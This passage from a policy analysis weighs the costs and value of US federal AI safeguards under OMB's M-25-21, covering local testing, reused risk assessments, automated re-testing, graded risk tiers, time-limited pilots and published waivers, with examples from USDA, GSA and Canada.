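Some tests take time however well an agency runs them. If a benefits office receives 100 new cases a week and needs to test the software on 300 of them, it has to wait three weeks. It can save that time by testing on past cases, but that won't show how employees will respond to the AI's advice. Although Stanford RegLab criticized red tape, it called testing in real conditions one of the most important parts of OMB's draft. It warned that an AI system developed on one hospital's patients can perform far worse at another,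 and that staff may rely on the advice too much or ignore it.

According to FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*, the Agriculture Department's inspector general found that the department put implementation ahead of safeguards, had no formal process for tracking its AI, and failed to meet the April 2026 requirement for safeguards on high-impact systems. The inspector general also warned that the department's AI could lack critical security controls. These findings concern risk, and the department may have avoided any harm so far.

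Central rules can also save work. Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses gives agencies a shared understanding of which systems need care. Without it, each agency would have to write its own list. Langevin expects small agencies to struggle most with that because they have few specialists. Pahlka's cascade could then start in dozens of agencies, each writing different cautious rules.

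Defenders of safeguards add that public distrust also slows adoption. Langevin cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Lawfare argues that people's willingness to accept government AI may depend on whether agencies follow the safeguards in OMB's memoranda. It is plausible that distrust slows adoption, but the poll asked about government regulation of AI, not government use of it. Most people also can't refuse to deal with an agency they distrust, so distrust probably slows agencies through Congress, the courts and their own employees.

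Faster service alone may not improve people's opinion of an agency. Brookings describes a survey of more than 13,000 air travelers whose opinion of airport security had improved. Facial recognition had helped shorten the lines, but their opinion improved because officers communicated better.

### Shorter procedures that keep their value

An agency can save most of the work of an assessment by reusing another agency's. The assessment remains useful if the second agency uses the same version of the software for the same task and tests it on a sample of its own cases. The hospital example shows why the local test matters. The second agency also needs access to the assessment, which OMB doesn't require anyone to publish, and the two agencies have to agree on the risk. Brookings found that one Justice Department office had listed a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend as high-impact,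 while another had listed what appears to be the same tool as not high-impact. An office that reuses an assessment should adopt its risk classification or explain in writing why its own use is different.

**Automated evidence**, which FedRAMP 20x uses for security, could also work for accuracy. An agency could save the résumés from its first test and rerun the software on them automatically whenever the vendor changes the model. That might take an hour instead of several weeks. Staff have to keep the test cases secret from the vendor and replace them as jobs and applicants change. Because testing only detects problems, someone also needs the authority to turn the software off if its score falls below a limit the agency set in advance.

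Stanford RegLab wanted OMB to scale the effort to the risk, with lighter rules for software that digitizes documents or finds evidence than for software that decides claims. It also wanted agencies to use existing human reviews instead of creating separate ones for AI, and M-25-21 now lets them build on existing appeals processes. The distinction between types of software is useful but can mislead. If a scanner that only digitizes documents reads a monthly income of $1,900 as $7,900, a family could lose its benefits. An agency should therefore base the effort on how much harm an error would do if unnoticed and how likely someone is to catch it.

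M-25-21 gives agencies little room for this. Outside pilots, a high-impact use has to meet all seven minimum practices unless the Chief AI Officer waives some of them, while other uses don't have to meet any, so officials have a strong reason to argue that a tool is not high-impact. OMB could add a middle level, modeled on Canada's graded risk levels, that requires testing and monitoring but no new appeals process for tools such as VA's clinical chatbots. Under the Canadian method, though, a department that understates the risk in its questionnaire gets an easier approval. Canada publishes the answers, which lets outsiders challenge them, but someone independent of the project should still check them first.

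The letter also asked OMB to let agencies use AI that is less biased than the existing process. This standard is fair, since human decisions can be biased too, but to apply it an agency needs data on how biased its current decisions are. In a study of 25 agencies' plans for an earlier order on racial equity, 21 reported serious problems with the data they needed, according to Pahlka. This is partly because privacy and paperwork laws limit what agencies can collect.

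**Time-limited pilots** let an agency learn from a small number of cases before it commits. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) finds that the leading states, including Maryland, Pennsylvania and Utah, use controlled test environments and structured pilots with documented evaluations. This finding doesn't establish that their software makes fewer mistakes. A pilot keeps its value if, before it begins, the agency writes down the end date, the measure of success and the result that would stop the project. M-25-21 sets no maximum length for exempt pilots and doesn't require an evaluation. An agency could therefore extend a pilot several times and learn only that staff had got used to the tool.

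**Published waivers** let an agency go ahead with a system when one safeguard doesn't suit it, while keeping the other six. The public needs to know which safeguard the agency waived, why, what protects people in the meantime and when the waiver ends. A second approver would also help. At GSA, a request goes to both the Chief AI Officer and a senior board, but the officer co-chairs the board. In March 2026, shortly before OMB's deadline for publishing waivers, Langevin listed the existing waivers at GSA and Homeland Security as "undisclosed", so outsiders could not tell whether those agencies had granted many waivers or none.
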